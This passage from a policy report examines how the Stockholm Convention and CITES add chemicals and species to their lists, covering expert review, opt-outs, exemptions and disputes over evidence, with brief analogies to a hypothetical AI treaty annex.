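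Panel members must follow rules on conflicts of interest, but diplomacy still affects who sits on the panel. In May 2025 the Central and Eastern European countries could not agree on their nominees, and the meeting lacked a quorum to settle the matter. Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists 15 experts whom the Conference elected for terms starting in May 2026, none from that region.

Under the treaty, the committee should seek consensus but may decide by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. It voted on the insecticide endosulfan at all three stages, from screening to the evaluation of controls.

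### The decision, and which countries it binds

The Conference, which meets every two years, makes the final decision. It must take due account of the committee's advice, including any scientific uncertainty, and decide "in a precautionary manner". Governments try for consensus, but the treaty allows a three-quarters vote if they fail. Neither Stockholm's members nor Rotterdam's have ever agreed on a general voting rule for their meetings, but this matters less for the Stockholm lists because the Stockholm treaty sets the majority needed to change an annex.

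A new listing takes effect one year after the United Nations notifies governments of it. Any country can opt out during that year, and can withdraw its opt-out later. Bélanger and Morin call this kind of arrangement a soft majority.

A country can also declare, when it ratifies the Convention, that no change to the lists will bind it until it ratifies that change separately. Australia, India and China all made this declaration. A government that does nothing about a change is therefore bound by it unless its country made the declaration, which probably partly explains the gaps that Bélanger and Morin found in those three countries' acceptances. The Conference has since added more chemicals, and each addition binds those three countries only if they ratify it. If the invented AI treaty offered the same choice, the countries that host leading developers would be the most likely to take it.

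### Four years for one group of chemicals, eleven for its relative

Chlorinated paraffins are oily or waxy chemicals that manufacturers add to PVC, paints, sealants and metal-cutting fluids. Regulators divide them by the length of their carbon chains. Short chains have 10 to 13 carbon atoms and medium chains have 14 to 17.

The United Kingdom proposed the medium-chain group in April 2021. The group passed the committee's screening in January 2022, for mixtures with at least 45% chlorine by weight, and the committee adopted the risk profile that September. In October 2023 it adopted the evaluation of controls, but asked for another year's work on how to define the group. It recommended listing in September 2024, and the Conference listed the group in Annex A in May 2025. The process took four years and one month, and the listing could not bind any country before mid-2026.

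| Step | Short-chain paraffins | Medium-chain paraffins | Chlorpyrifos | Brominated dioxins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee passes screening | 2006 | January 2022 | January 2022 | September 2024 |
| Committee adopts risk profile | 2015 | September 2022 | October 2023 | Put off in October 2025 |
| Committee recommends listing | 2016 | September 2024 | September 2024 | |
| Conference lists it | 2017 | May 2025 | May 2025 | |

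The short-chain group spent ten years with the committee, nine of them between screening and the risk profile. Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the delay partly to industry's wide use of these chemicals. Wide use can't be the whole explanation, because the medium-chain group is also widely used and got through the same stage in eight months. The earlier case probably helped, because by 2022 the committee had already accepted that a close chemical relative travels far and does harm, so it had fewer questions to settle.

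The comparison also shows a weakness of listing one group at a time. Manufacturers could switch from the shorter chains to the longer ones during the eight years between the two listings. The two flame retardants that are Norway's and the EU's candidates raise the same problem. The EU's candidate, TBPH, has replaced some of the brominated flame retardants that the Convention already bans.

Drafters can guard against substitution by listing a whole family of chemicals, but then they have to define which chemicals belong to it. The committee thought it had settled this for the medium-chain group, but the Conference reopened the question in 2025, and the talks ran well into the second week of the meetings. By then many national experts had flown home, because the organisers had scheduled the Stockholm business for the first week, and only a few of the remaining delegates fully understood the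 chemistry.

Governments use a more promising arrangement for several groups of PFAS, the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. The annex defines each group in words, and that definition creates the legal duty. The committee then keeps an "indicative list" of substances that fall within the definition, including some that nobody has yet made, and can update it without an amendment. China's committee member, Xuezhi Xiao, objected that the legal status of such lists is unclear and that overlaps between them could confuse the people enforcing the rules. His concern is reasonable, since a customs officer may treat the list as the law. Even so, the arrangement would suit an AI annex well. Governments could define "multi-agent risk" in a sentence and let the panel keep the list of known failure types it covers.

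### How much data is enough?

The committee's hardest recent case involves chemicals that nobody makes on purpose. Dioxins are highly toxic by-products of burning and industrial heating, and those containing chlorine have been on the Convention's lists from the start. According to *Further background information revised draft risk profile*, a UK government note, Switzerland proposed adding dioxins and related furans that contain bromine, or both bromine and chlorine. Many of these form when people burn or recycle plastics containing brominated flame retardants.

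Some committee members expected an easy decision because the measures that limit chlorinated dioxins would also limit the brominated ones, so acting would cost little. But the lack of commercial interest also meant that few laboratories had studied the chemicals. Up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, far more than anyone has tested. The drafters filled the gaps by read-across, estimating the toxicity of untested chemicals from that of similar ones. An Austrian observer defended this because the brominated dioxins act on the same receptor in the body as the chlorinated ones.

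Xiao and India's member, Amit Raj, would not adopt the risk profile at the October 2025 meeting. They did not deny that the chemicals were toxic or that they travelled, but they wanted evidence connecting the transport to the harm, including an estimate of the risk the chemicals pose after travelling a long way. Xiao said the evidence was too weak, partly because there was too little research on human cancer and nobody had ruled out nearby emissions.

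Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia replied that the objectors could offer nothing to disprove the case. Xiao answered that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the chemical to move forward. The treaty somewhat supports Munyinda, since Article 8 says a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal from proceeding. But it doesn't say how much certainty is enough, so both sides could claim to be following it.

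Experienced members said it is almost impossible to prove, for any chemical, the link the objectors wanted between its long-distance travel and harm far away. One member could remember only a single persistent organic pollutant with evidence good enough to show this conclusively. The committee normally finds that a chemical persists in the environment, travels long distances, builds up in living things and is toxic, and infers that it will do harm far away. If direct proof had been required, most of the 22 additions to the lists would probably have failed.

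Still, a serious argument supports the objectors. If the committee always infers harm from the same four properties, the risk profile can become a longer version of the screening test, and the purpose of the extra stage is unclear. The problem would be worse for an AI annex, because a panel that insisted on proof of harm from deployed systems could wait a long time for it.

*Chemical review panel delays action highly toxic substances threatening health and environment*, by the campaign group IPEN, quotes a researcher who found that eating one egg from near an electronic-waste site in Ghana would exceed the tolerable intake for a year. This doesn't answer Xiao, because pollution beside a waste site comes from a local source. Detections in remote parts of Sweden and Finland are more relevant to the dispute.

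Fifteen members spoke in favour of adopting the profile and adding information later. Xiao opposed voting, and even objected to the chair setting out options, because that might look like a vote. With 30 members present, 20 votes would have been enough, but the chair put the decision off for a year, so nobody knows whether the supporters had them. IPEN blamed "a few individuals" for blocking progress. The BRS Secretariat's *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025) reported that the experts agreed the chemicals met the criteria for POPs but not on whether global controls were warranted.

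Some participants suspected that the dispute was really about plastics. One way to reduce brominated dioxins is to regulate the flame retardants they come from, which are used in plastics and have large markets. This suspicion is plausible, but it rests on what delegates told reporters. India and China would not have been bound by a listing they didn't ratify, so their formal duties can't explain the resistance. Either their experts found the evidence weak, or somebody was concerned about the effect on trade and on later proposals.

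By February 2026 the committee's drafters had a second revised profile, the POPs Review Committee's *Polybrominated dibenzo-p-dioxins and dibenzofurans* (2026). According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026), the agenda for the meeting of 21 to 25 September 2026 included this profile and the screening of TBPH and of Norway's candidate, another brominated flame retardant widely used in plastics.

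The postponement delays the decision by more than a year because of the Conference's calendar. Had the committee adopted the profile in 2025, it could have finished evaluating controls in September 2026, in time for the next Conference, which the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the 2027 Meetings of the conferences of the Parties* lists for April 2027 in Panama. Starting the evaluation in September 2026 would push the decision to 2029. Chlorpyrifos fared better after the committee put off its risk profile in 2022 because some members questioned how severe its effects were. It caught up with the medium-chain paraffins, which needed their extra year for a different reason.

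### Where exemptions come from

The Conference has never rejected a chemical the committee recommended, but it often changes the terms of the listing. A specific exemption lets countries that register for it keep using or making a listed chemical for a stated purpose. Registrations normally expire after five years, although the Conference can extend them for up to five more. Once no country remains registered for an exemption, no country can register for it again.

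The committee recommended exemptions for the chemicals that the Conference listed in 2025, and governments then asked for many more. For chlorpyrifos, they ruled out a general farming exemption and narrowed the requests to particular combinations of crop and pest. They then added exemptions for controlling locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, and borers and termites in building foundations. Many governments cited food security and the lack of alternatives proven in their own conditions. The exemptions for medium-chain paraffins cover, among other uses, PVC in construction, medical cables, leather treatment, aerospace sealants and ammunition markings, and some last until 2041.

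Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the committee had either never heard of most of these extra uses or had examined them and found no need for an exemption. One delegate complained that the requests "bypassed rigorous review". The EU asked governments to stop making such requests, although an observer recalled that the EU had itself sought exemptions for defence uses of the paraffins.

Some of the late requests were probably opportunistic, but often governments hadn't known about the uses in time. Timo Seppälä, Finland's committee member, noted that several countries had looked into their own uses only after the committee had finished, and that the defence sector had withheld information. Companies may not know either, because a car can have up to 9,000 components and the makers of many of them don't disclose their chemicals until a law requires it. Xiao suggested that countries are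 asking for exemptions "just in case" because they aren't sure whether they will need them.

UV-328 shows what can happen when a listing lacks an exemption. While the committee was reviewing the chemical, the aviation industry said it was already moving to alternatives in sealing tapes and adhesives. The Conference listed UV-328 in 2023 without an exemption for those uses. It then emerged that nearly 4,000 aircraft on order for more than 60 countries contained it. Each had eight or nine grams, for a total of only about 35 kilograms.

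Countries expecting deliveries would have broken the treaty over a few grams of glue, so several opted out of the UV-328 listing altogether. This also freed them from any duty on the chemical's main use in plastics. In 2025 Ethiopia proposed amending the entry, which the Conference had never done after listing a chemical. Governments feared that companies would learn to ignore the committee and make their requests years later. They agreed to an exemption that covers only use and ends by the close of 2030, required annual reports from countries relying on it, and strongly urged one another not to make such late requests again.

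### Do exemptions hollow out a listing or make it possible?

IPEN argues that many of the 2025 exemptions had no justification and damage the Convention's credibility. A South African observer said the Conference appeared to have undone the committee's work, and wanted countries to show that they had assessed several alternatives before getting an exemption. A United States observer took nearly the opposite view, saying that the treaty does not require countries to justify an exemption and that the aim is to "turn off the tap" over the long run instead of chasing small uses.

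The number of exemptions is a poor guide to which side is right, since one exemption can cover 35 kilograms and another most of a market. The aircraft exemption barely weakens the UV-328 listing. The paraffin exemptions are much more worrying, because the chemicals are used mainly in PVC, and the PVC exemptions cover a good deal of construction outside living spaces. Chlorpyrifos falls somewhere in between, and judging it fairly would require figures on how many tonnes farmers apply against the pests covered by its exemptions.

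An exemption also needs comparing with what governments would do without it. A country that uses an exemption still has to register it, stop all other uses and accept an end date, while a country that opts out has none of these duties. The opt-outs over UV-328 are the best evidence that a listing with too few exemptions can do worse than one with many. It's less clear whether the chlorpyrifos listing would have failed without its exemptions, because governments could have resorted to a three-quarters vote. But the losing countries could then have opted out, and some of them are presumably heavy users.

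Exemptions can also fall out of use, as intended. The Convention listed PFOS, a fluorinated chemical used in firefighting foam and metal plating, in 2009 but permitted many uses. A Chinese observer told the committee in 2025 that China had stopped making it by December 2023. Brazil, which used it to make bait for leaf-cutting ants, imported none from China in 2023 or 2024. The listing may not be the only cause, since companies had other reasons to abandon PFOS, but the permitted uses evidently didn't sustain the trade.

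End dates are sometimes extended, however. In 2025 South Korea obtained four more years, until June 2030, for firefighting foams containing PFOS and the related chemical PFOA. The use of DDT for malaria control has no fixed end date, and the Conference reconsiders it at each meeting. African governments said in 2025 that they still needed DDT because they lacked alternatives.

The exemptions have probably done more to make listings possible than to weaken them, provided that they expire and that someone checks the larger ones. Their weak point is timing, because governments make many of their requests at the Conference, after the experts have finished and sometimes after they have left. Some committee members want to contact industry earlier and to allow two years for evaluating controls when a chemical has many uses. The aerospace industry's association supports more time. It says its first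 surveys find many uses of a chemical, but the number falls once companies talk to their suppliers. A longer evaluation would therefore shorten the list of exemptions but delay the listing.

For the medium-chain paraffins, the Conference instead wrote reviews into the listing itself. The committee will review the threshold below which a mixture is not controlled, currently 3% by weight, in time for the Conference after next, and the exemptions in time for the one after that. Members already disagree about the purpose of the reviews. A campaign group from Alaska wants the threshold cut to 0.1%, while Raj has argued that the review should focus on adding or extending exemptions.

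## Do countries follow the evidence when they list species under CITES?

The members of CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, vote on contested listings, reject some of them, and hear from several sets of advisers who often disagree. Their decisions are harder to predict than those of the Stockholm Convention's members, who have listed every chemical that their expert committee recommended, though often on looser terms. This makes CITES a better test of whether governments follow expert advice when they are free to ignore it.

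CITES took effect in 1975 and now has 185 members. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025), its lists cover more than 40,900 species, most of them plants. At their meeting in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025, the members considered 50 proposals to change the lists and held 46 rounds of voting, some on budgets and procedure.

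### What the appendices do and how countries change them

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES, 1973) lists species threatened with extinction in Appendix I if trade affects or could affect them. Each shipment needs a permit from the exporting country and another from the importing country, which may not issue one for mainly commercial purposes. This rules out ordinary commercial trade in wild specimens. Appendix II lists species that could become threatened without trade controls. Trade in these species is allowed, but the exporting country may issue a permit only if its scientific authority advises that the export will not harm the species' survival. This advice is called a non-detriment finding.

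Appendix II also includes look-alikes, species that customs officers could confuse with a protected one. Appendix III covers species that a single country has listed, without a vote, to get help controlling trade.

Any member can propose a change to Appendix I or II, at least 150 days before a meeting. A change needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count. At the 2022 meeting, countries listed the requiem sharks by 88 votes to 29, with 17 abstaining. Scanlon, who once ran the CITES Secretariat, and Zhou point out that fewer than half of the members voted for the listing.

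One vote can decide whether a proposal passes. In Samarkand, 79 countries voted to list guggul, a plant with a traded resin, and 39 voted against, which was just enough for the listing to pass. On another day, 79 countries voted for a review of the look-alike rule, but it failed because 40 voted against.

A change takes effect 90 days after the meeting for every member that has not entered a reservation, the CITES version of an opt-out, by then. While a reservation lasts, the treaty treats that state as a non-member for trade in the species concerned. This is a soft majority in Bélanger and Morin's terms. Gehring and Ruffing (2008), in *When Arguments Prevail Over Power*, point out that the trade rules apply at both ends, so a listed species can be traded unhindered only if the exporter and the importer both opt out.

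Scanlon and Zhou say that outvoted countries usually go along with the majority, and that attitudes can soften after a listing. Members rejected a proposal on hammerhead sharks at one meeting, narrowly adopted a revised one at the next, and three meetings after that added more hammerheads by consensus. Members have begun to postpone the start of a listing by 12, 18 or 24 months to give countries time to prepare, which weakens the main advantage of a 90-day rule.

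Changing the treaty's text is far slower, because two-thirds of the members first have to accept an amendment formally.

### The criteria, applied to one shark

For its first two decades, CITES had only loose listing criteria. Gehring and Ruffing describe a widespread impression that the lists favoured appealing animals over less popular ones such as invertebrates. In 1989 members voted to ban the ivory trade over the protests of southern African countries, which said their elephants were not in danger, and some unhappy governments looked into leaving and founding a rival treaty. Zimbabwe then asked for new criteria and for a veto for the countries where a species lives. Members refused the veto but agreed to write the criteria, which they adopted by consensus in 1994 as Resolution Conf. 9.24.

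A species belongs in Appendix I if trade affects or may affect it and it meets at least one of three biological tests. The figures below come from CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, which members have since revised again.

| Test | Guideline figure |
|---|---|
| Small wild population, with a further weakness such as a continuing decline | Fewer than 5,000 individuals, or fewer than 500 for a very small subpopulation |
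| Restricted range, with a further weakness such as fragmentation | None |
| Marked decline over the long term | Down to 5–30% of the original level, or 5–20% for most commercially fished species |
| Marked recent decline | At least 50% in ten years or three generations, whichever is longer; for small populations, at least 20% in five years or two generations |

The last two rows show two ways to meet the third test. The resolution gives all the figures as examples, because species differ too much for one number to suit them all.

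The Appendix II criteria are less precise. A species qualifies if countries know, or can infer or project, that trade rules are needed to keep it from qualifying for Appendix I within five to ten years. It also qualifies if the rules are needed to stop harvesting from reducing it to a level that might endanger its survival.

In 2004 Madagascar and Australia proposed the great white shark for Appendix II. Good data were scarce because the shark is rare and migrates widely, so the two countries used signs such as falling catches to estimate that its numbers had dropped by 60%. If that is right, 40% of the original population remained. Under the guidelines for fished species, the shark's range is too large to count as restricted, and nobody had a reliable count, so the case for listing depends on the decline. For a slow-breeding fish, the Appendix I level is 15–20% of the original population,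 well below 40%. A stable population can qualify for Appendix II if it is within five to ten percentage points of the Appendix I level, which means 30% at most, so the shark fails this test too.

The shark could still qualify if its population was falling fast enough to reach the Appendix I level within about ten years. Falling from 40% to 20% in that time means losing nearly 7% a year. Nobody knew whether the shark was declining that quickly, so experts could apply the same criteria carefully and still disagree.

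The word "infer" also gives governments a lot of discretion. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2025) noted that the dorcas gazelle had declined by 30% worldwide despite its Appendix III listing, and reasoned that one could fairly infer a need for non-detriment findings. The strength of that inference depends on how much trade had contributed to the decline. Countries listed the gazelle in Appendix II.

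### Why the better argument should win

Gehring and Ruffing distinguish bargaining, in which outcomes depend on power, from arguing, in which people test claims against criteria they have already agreed on. They think CITES pushes governments towards arguing because it splits decisions into separate stages. Governments wrote the criteria in advance, behind Gehring's partial veil of ignorance. For each proposal, the Secretariat collects evidence from governments, scientists and campaign groups and makes a recommendation before governments vote.

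Governments also have little to bargain with when they decide on a single species, because listing it burdens only a few countries. Most of the others have no stake in that species but want the treaty to work. Gehring and Ruffing expect these countries to back whichever side has the better case under the criteria.

Researchers used three disputes from 2002 and 2004 to test whether countries follow the evidence when they list species. The case for listing the humphead wrasse, a reef fish that restaurants in China and Southeast Asia sell as a luxury, rested on good data, including 24 independent underwater studies that recorded a decline. Indonesia first opposed the listing but changed its mind after the consultation produced more evidence, and countries listed the fish by consensus.

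Big-leaf mahogany also had good data, but Brazil, Peru and Bolivia, the main producers, fought the listing. It passed by 68 votes to 30, barely above the two-thirds threshold, and none of the three entered a reservation. The Secretariat could say only that the great white shark "may meet the criteria". Countries listed it by 87 votes to 34, and Japan, Iceland, Norway and Palau entered reservations.

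Gehring and Ruffing conclude that good evidence persuades opponents or lets a majority outvote them, and that weak evidence leaves governments free to follow their interests. The cases fit this well, but the Secretariat recommended listing all three species, and countries did so. A majority that favored listing species regardless of the evidence would have produced the same results. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases in which the advisers recommended against listing.

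### Advisers who read the same criteria differently

Those cases exist mainly for fish, because marine proposals have more than one official assessor. The treaty requires the Secretariat to consult intergovernmental bodies that deal with marine species, most importantly the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Some fishing nations have long argued that fish stocks are the FAO's responsibility, not CITES's. The FAO now convenes a panel of fisheries experts before each meeting.

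Two conservation organisations, IUCN and TRAFFIC, also publish a joint analysis of the proposals. IUCN keeps the Red List, a catalogue of species and their risk of extinction, and TRAFFIC monitors the wildlife trade. Some governments commission their own advice. Norway, for example, commissioned *Assessment of listing proposals submitted for CITES CoP20* (de Boer, Blaalid and colleagues, 2025).

In 1987 CITES members discussed creating a single scientific committee to assess proposals, but rejected the idea. According to Gehring and Ruffing, they feared that having governments and interest groups deliberate directly would damage the science.

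The advisers apply the same resolution but get very different results. Friedman (2025), an FAO official, compared their assessments of proposals for commercially fished species. For the meetings from 2004 to 2022, the FAO panel found that 51% of proposals met the criteria, the Secretariat recommended adopting 78%, and Friedman inferred support for 94% from the IUCN and TRAFFIC analyses. For the 11 proposals submitted for the Samarkand meeting, the figures were 9%, 27% (preliminary) and 91%.

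Biology can't explain a gap that wide. Part of it probably comes from disagreement over the burden of proof, as in the Stockholm committee's dispute over brominated dioxins. Under the resolution, countries should act in the best interest of a species when its status is uncertain. An adviser who gives this rule a lot of weight will support a listing based on limited data, while one who first wants to see a measured decline will not.

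Critics also point to each adviser's background. IUCN and TRAFFIC are conservation bodies, while the FAO works with fisheries ministries, and Japan, which opposes many marine listings, helped pay for the FAO panel's 2025 meeting. But the panel does not always oppose listings. Sampson, in *FAO Backs Trade Controls To Save Sawfish, Eels*, reported that an earlier FAO panel supported controls on sawfish and the European eel.

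FAO (2025) gives the panel's verdict on each of the 11 proposals, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin records what countries then did.

| Proposal | FAO panel: criteria met? | Countries' decision | Votes for and against, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceanic whitetip shark to Appendix I | No | Adopted | 110–22 |
| School shark and smoothhounds to Appendix II | No | Adopted | |
| Manta and devil rays to Appendix I | No, too little evidence of decline | Adopted | |
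| Whale shark to Appendix I | No | Adopted | |
| Zero export quota for giant guitarfishes | No, too little evidence of decline | Adopted | 105–23 |
| Zero export quota for wedgefishes | No, too little evidence of decline | Adopted | 118–20 |
| Gulper sharks to Appendix II | No, too little evidence of decline | Adopted | 113–19 |
| All anguillid eels to Appendix II | No | Rejected | 35–100 |
| Six sea cucumbers to Appendix II | No | Rejected | 59–72 |
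| Golden sandfish to Appendix II | Yes | Adopted | |
| South African abalone to Appendix II | No | Withdrawn | |

Countries decided ten of these proposals and went against the FAO panel on seven, but they did not necessarily ignore the evidence each time. On four of the seven, the panel objected that it had too little evidence of decline, and a country that voted yes could fairly say that it was following the precautionary rule. The IUCN and TRAFFIC analyses also leaned towards adoption in nearly every case.

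The school shark listing is harder to defend on the evidence. PerishableNews' *Global Fishing Industry Urges CITES Parties to Reject 3 Species Proposals* (2025), a statement from an industry coalition, reported that the Secretariat's final assessment advised rejecting that proposal too. Countries adopted it anyway, with an 18-month delay, which suggests that many governments favour protecting sharks whatever the Secretariat recommends. Countries did reject the sea cucumber listing, which the same Secretariat assessments also advised against.

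### The eels that nobody can tell apart

Countries rejected a proposal to list more eel species, even though the Secretariat found that it met one of the criteria. They had agreed to put the European eel in Appendix II in 2007, and IUCN has classed it as Critically Endangered since 2008. FishSec's *Proposal to list all Anguillid eels under Appendix II of CITES rejected* (2025) reports that the EU and Panama wanted to add every other species in the genus.

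Traders ship young eels to fish farms, which raise them. According to Stein (2025), the species can be distinguished only by a DNA test, and buyers switched to other species or to illegal supplies after the European eel was listed. By 2022 the main source was American eel from Haiti. Manufacturers of chlorinated paraffins could similarly switch to other groups when only the short-chain group was on the Stockholm lists.

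The advisers were sceptical of the proposal's case on population decline. AgNavigator's *Eels on edge* (2025) quotes Japan's then agriculture minister as saying that, in the Secretariat's assessment, the Japanese and American eels did not qualify for listing on grounds of depletion. But the Secretariat found that the unlisted eels qualified as look-alikes. Sustainable Eel Group, which supported the listing, says in *Proposal 35* that both the Secretariat and the IUCN and TRAFFIC analysis favoured adoption.

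Japan, which imports eel from China, Taiwan and South Korea, called the proposal unscientific and said Europe should deal with its own problem. The United States thought its domestic rules were sufficient. The African Union objected to a "blanket listing" of the whole genus. Other opponents mentioned fishers' livelihoods and said rapid identification kits already existed.

The argument about the kits is the strongest of these, because the look-alike test depends on whether enforcement officers are unlikely to be able to distinguish the species. A cheap and reliable kit at every port would considerably weaken the case for listing. But the UK accepted that the test was met, and seizures of mislabelled eels suggest that customs services cannot yet reliably tell the species apart.

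Resolution 9.24 is also unclear on whether look-alikes must be listed. In its main text, species that meet the look-alike test "should" be in Appendix II, but the annex containing the test uses "may". A country could therefore accept the Secretariat's finding and still vote no without breaking the rules. The defeated review of the look-alike rule could have clarified this. A list of AI risks would need a similar rule if developers could relabel a system to escape a listed category, and its drafters would do well to decide from the start whether meeting the test obliges anyone to act.

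The Sustainable Eel Group blames coordinated lobbying that reached every member months before the vote. Lobbyists work on the other side too. *Think Before You Act* (Cooney, Challender and colleagues, 2021) draws on a 2019 study by Challender and MacMillan of how outside groups influence changes to the appendices. It argues that concerns outside the treaty's scope, such as animal rights, may affect listing decisions, and that animal protection groups have far more influence at meetings than the rural communities who live with the wildlife. Challender co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent. Lobbying is also hard to measure because the most contested proposals are decided by secret ballot, and nobody can check how a government voted.

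### Species that never reach a vote

Votes can show bias only on species that some government has proposed. To study the rest, Eyal Frank and David Wilcove compared CITES with the Red List. The University of Chicago's *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process* summarises their results. Of 958 species that the Red List identifies as endangered by international trade, 28%, or nearly 270, had no CITES protection. In 62% of cases, species had waited as long as 19 years for protection or were still waiting, some after 24 years, and the most threatened species did no better.

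Frank and Wilcove warn that such delays could cause extinctions. Their comparison uses the Red List as its standard, which is reasonable but not neutral, because IUCN is also the adviser most inclined to support listings. Even so, if countries were following the evidence, they should have listed the most threatened species fastest, and they didn't. A likely reason is that no government has to propose a listing, and one with little trade in a species gains little from preparing a proposal.

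However, CITES had protected 36% of the species before the Red List identified them as threatened by trade. Its members may have had information that IUCN lacked, or IUCN may have been short of staff. Some listings also cover whole families or genera, which protects species that nobody has assessed individually. Broad entries can therefore apply before there is evidence for each case, which is useful for a list of AI risks if the drafters can tolerate some that turn out to be unnecessary.

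### The steps before down-listing

Resolution 9.24 makes it deliberately harder to loosen control than to tighten it. A species in Appendix I may not come off the lists directly. It has to move to Appendix II first, and countries must then monitor the effects of trade for at least two intervals between meetings, which is about six years at the current pace. Before that move, its supporters normally have to show that it no longer meets any Appendix I test and that one of three safeguards applies:

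- Traders don't want the species, and moving it would not stimulate trade in any other Appendix I species or make enforcement harder for one.
- Traders may want it, but the countries where it lives manage and police the trade well enough to satisfy the other members.
- The proposal includes an export quota or another special measure, with effective enforcement behind it.

Ranching schemes have a separate route. If a country breaks its quota, the CITES committees can start the process of moving the species back to Appendix I. A species should also stay in Appendix II if removing it would probably make it qualify for listing again within five to ten years.

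In Samarkand, countries adopted 31 of the 34 proposals to tighten control, a few in a weaker form, and five of the 13 proposals to loosen it. Three other proposals were technical. The difference could reflect a bias against loosening, or the proposals to loosen control could have been less well supported.

The five proposals that passed were mostly easy cases. South Africa asked to remove the bontebok, an antelope found only there, after its numbers recovered. Mexico asked to move the Guadalupe fur seal to Appendix II and to remove the Caribbean monk seal, which is probably extinct. Countries agreed to move a South American conifer to Appendix II only after Argentina added a zero export quota for wild specimens traded commercially.

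The saiga, an antelope, was the hardest of the five. Kazakhstan's herd grew from 21,000 in 2003 to nearly four million in 2025. The species was already in Appendix II with an export quota of zero, and Kazakhstan asked to exempt its own animals. Mongolia, whose herd is still fragile, feared that legal exports would provide cover for poaching. Countries agreed to the exemption after Kazakhstan negotiated extra safeguards with the United States, the EU and the UK. Members evidently respond to a recovery when it is dramatic enough and the proposer accepts conditions.

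The peregrine falcon is evidence for bias. Canada wanted to move it from Appendix I to Appendix II, as it had at an earlier meeting. IWMC, a group that favours wildlife trade, backed the earlier attempt in its *Table of Recommendations on Proposals* (2021). Britain and China agreed that the falcon no longer met the biological tests for Appendix I, but the EU and Argentina replied that the global data were insufficient. BirdLife International, a conservation group, accepted that some of the older data were poor but said that current data showed the bird to be of least concern worldwide. Canada's supporters accepted New Zealand's proposal of a zero quota for commercial trade in wild birds, but the move to Appendix II was still rejected, with 61 votes for and 74 against.

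Canada appears to have had the better case on the biology. The opponents' reported argument was about data, but the data were good enough for a conservation group to call the species secure, so the vote is difficult to reconcile with the criteria. An opponent could still argue that the safeguard requires effective enforcement, and that smugglers might pass off wild falcons as captive-bred. The same kind of uncertainty about data led countries to list the manta rays, and in both cases they chose the stricter control.

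Namibia's three proposals to sell rhino horn and ivory failed by wider margins, the ivory one by 81 votes to 22. Its rhino and elephant populations have recovered, though less than the saiga. Opponents mostly didn't dispute this, but they feared that legal sales would raise demand and endanger animals in other countries. Some blamed a one-off ivory sale in 2008 for an increase in poaching. Namibia argued that it needed the money for conservation and that the treaty penalized it for its success.

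### Should the criteria ask what a listing will do?

The opponents of Namibia's proposals were reasoning about consequences, and Cooney and colleagues say the listing process lacks such reasoning. They argue that the criteria cover whether a species is in trade and how threatened it is, but not whether listing it would help. The process rests on the assumption that restricting trade is good for a threatened species.

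They give examples where this assumption looks wrong. Governments have twice proposed the polar bear for Appendix I, although melting sea ice is its main threat. Under that listing, Inuit hunters would still hunt for food and cultural reasons, but would lose export income and perhaps some of their interest in conservation. When seahorses went into Appendix II, the Philippines banned the trade, and evidence suggests a black market followed, with higher prices and new fishers entering it. Illegal trade in pangolins and some orchids thrived after their Appendix I listings.

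The paper accepts that trade bans can work. It credits them with helping the vicuña, a small relative of the llama, recover from heavy poaching, after which communities began to sell its wool legally. It argues that a ban works best when trade is the main threat, the species is in danger everywhere it lives, trade does nothing useful for it, and governments have a realistic conservation plan.

This claim is too broad. The safeguards on down-listing require countries to consider whether a change would stimulate trade or cause enforcement problems for other species, so the criteria do take consequences into account, but only when a country proposes loosening control. Countries have no equivalent duty to consider whether tightening control would create a black market. The criteria are better criticized for this one-sidedness than for lacking any test of consequences, and the one-sidedness probably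 contributes to the difference in success rates in Samarkand.

Countries listed the giraffe in Appendix II in 2019, although IUCN and TRAFFIC found no evidence that international trade threatened any population. In 2025 South Africa and others tried to take eight countries' giraffes off the list. WWF accepted that these populations were generally well managed and stable or growing, but declined to support the proposal because the criteria advise against listing some populations of a species and leaving the rest off entirely. Countries that saw little benefit in the listing from the start therefore can't easily have their populations removed.

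Defenders of the present system reply that CITES is a science-based treaty and that members should consider only biological and trade evidence. Cooney and colleagues report that this argument has repeatedly succeeded at CITES meetings, including against proposals to consider the livelihoods of people who depend on wildlife. Gehring and Ruffing's theory helps explain its appeal. Outsiders can check a population count, but they mostly can't check a prediction about smugglers and customs officers, and the governments with the most to lose would supply much of the information. Any exporter could predict a black market and ask to keep its species off the list. Before 1994, when the criteria were loose, governments argued about such things, and the treaty nearly split.

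This is a good reason to keep predictions out of the biological tests, but not out of the whole process. Delegates discuss consequences anyway, as they did over ivory, without an expert assessment to check their claims. CITES members could consider consequences at a separate stage, as the Stockholm committee does with costs. They could ask the Secretariat for a short forecast of how traders would respond, published apart from its finding on the criteria, and compare the forecast with the trade data at a later meeting.

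The same separation would suit the invented AI treaty. A panel would first decide whether multi-agent risk meets the listing criteria, then report separately on whether listing it would make agents safer or mainly move their developers to countries outside the treaty. Developers would predict that they would move, and if the panel combined the two questions, that prediction could keep a real hazard off the list.

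## How quickly can a list take in a hazard that nobody foresaw?

The Stockholm Convention's members took four years to list medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, even though they had already banned a close chemical relative. A hazard that nobody foresaw could do most of its damage in that time. Lawmakers have tried to shorten the wait by counting silence as approval, by controlling a hazard provisionally while experts assess it, by listing whole families of hazards at once, and by replacing the list with a test that can be applied to things nobody has named yet.

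### How silence changes the list of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* makes the main text very hard to amend. A majority of all members must vote for an amendment, nobody may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Paragraph 4 allows a simpler route for administrative or technical changes to most parts of the annexes, and requires all changes to the chemical lists to use it. Paragraph 5 sets out the steps:

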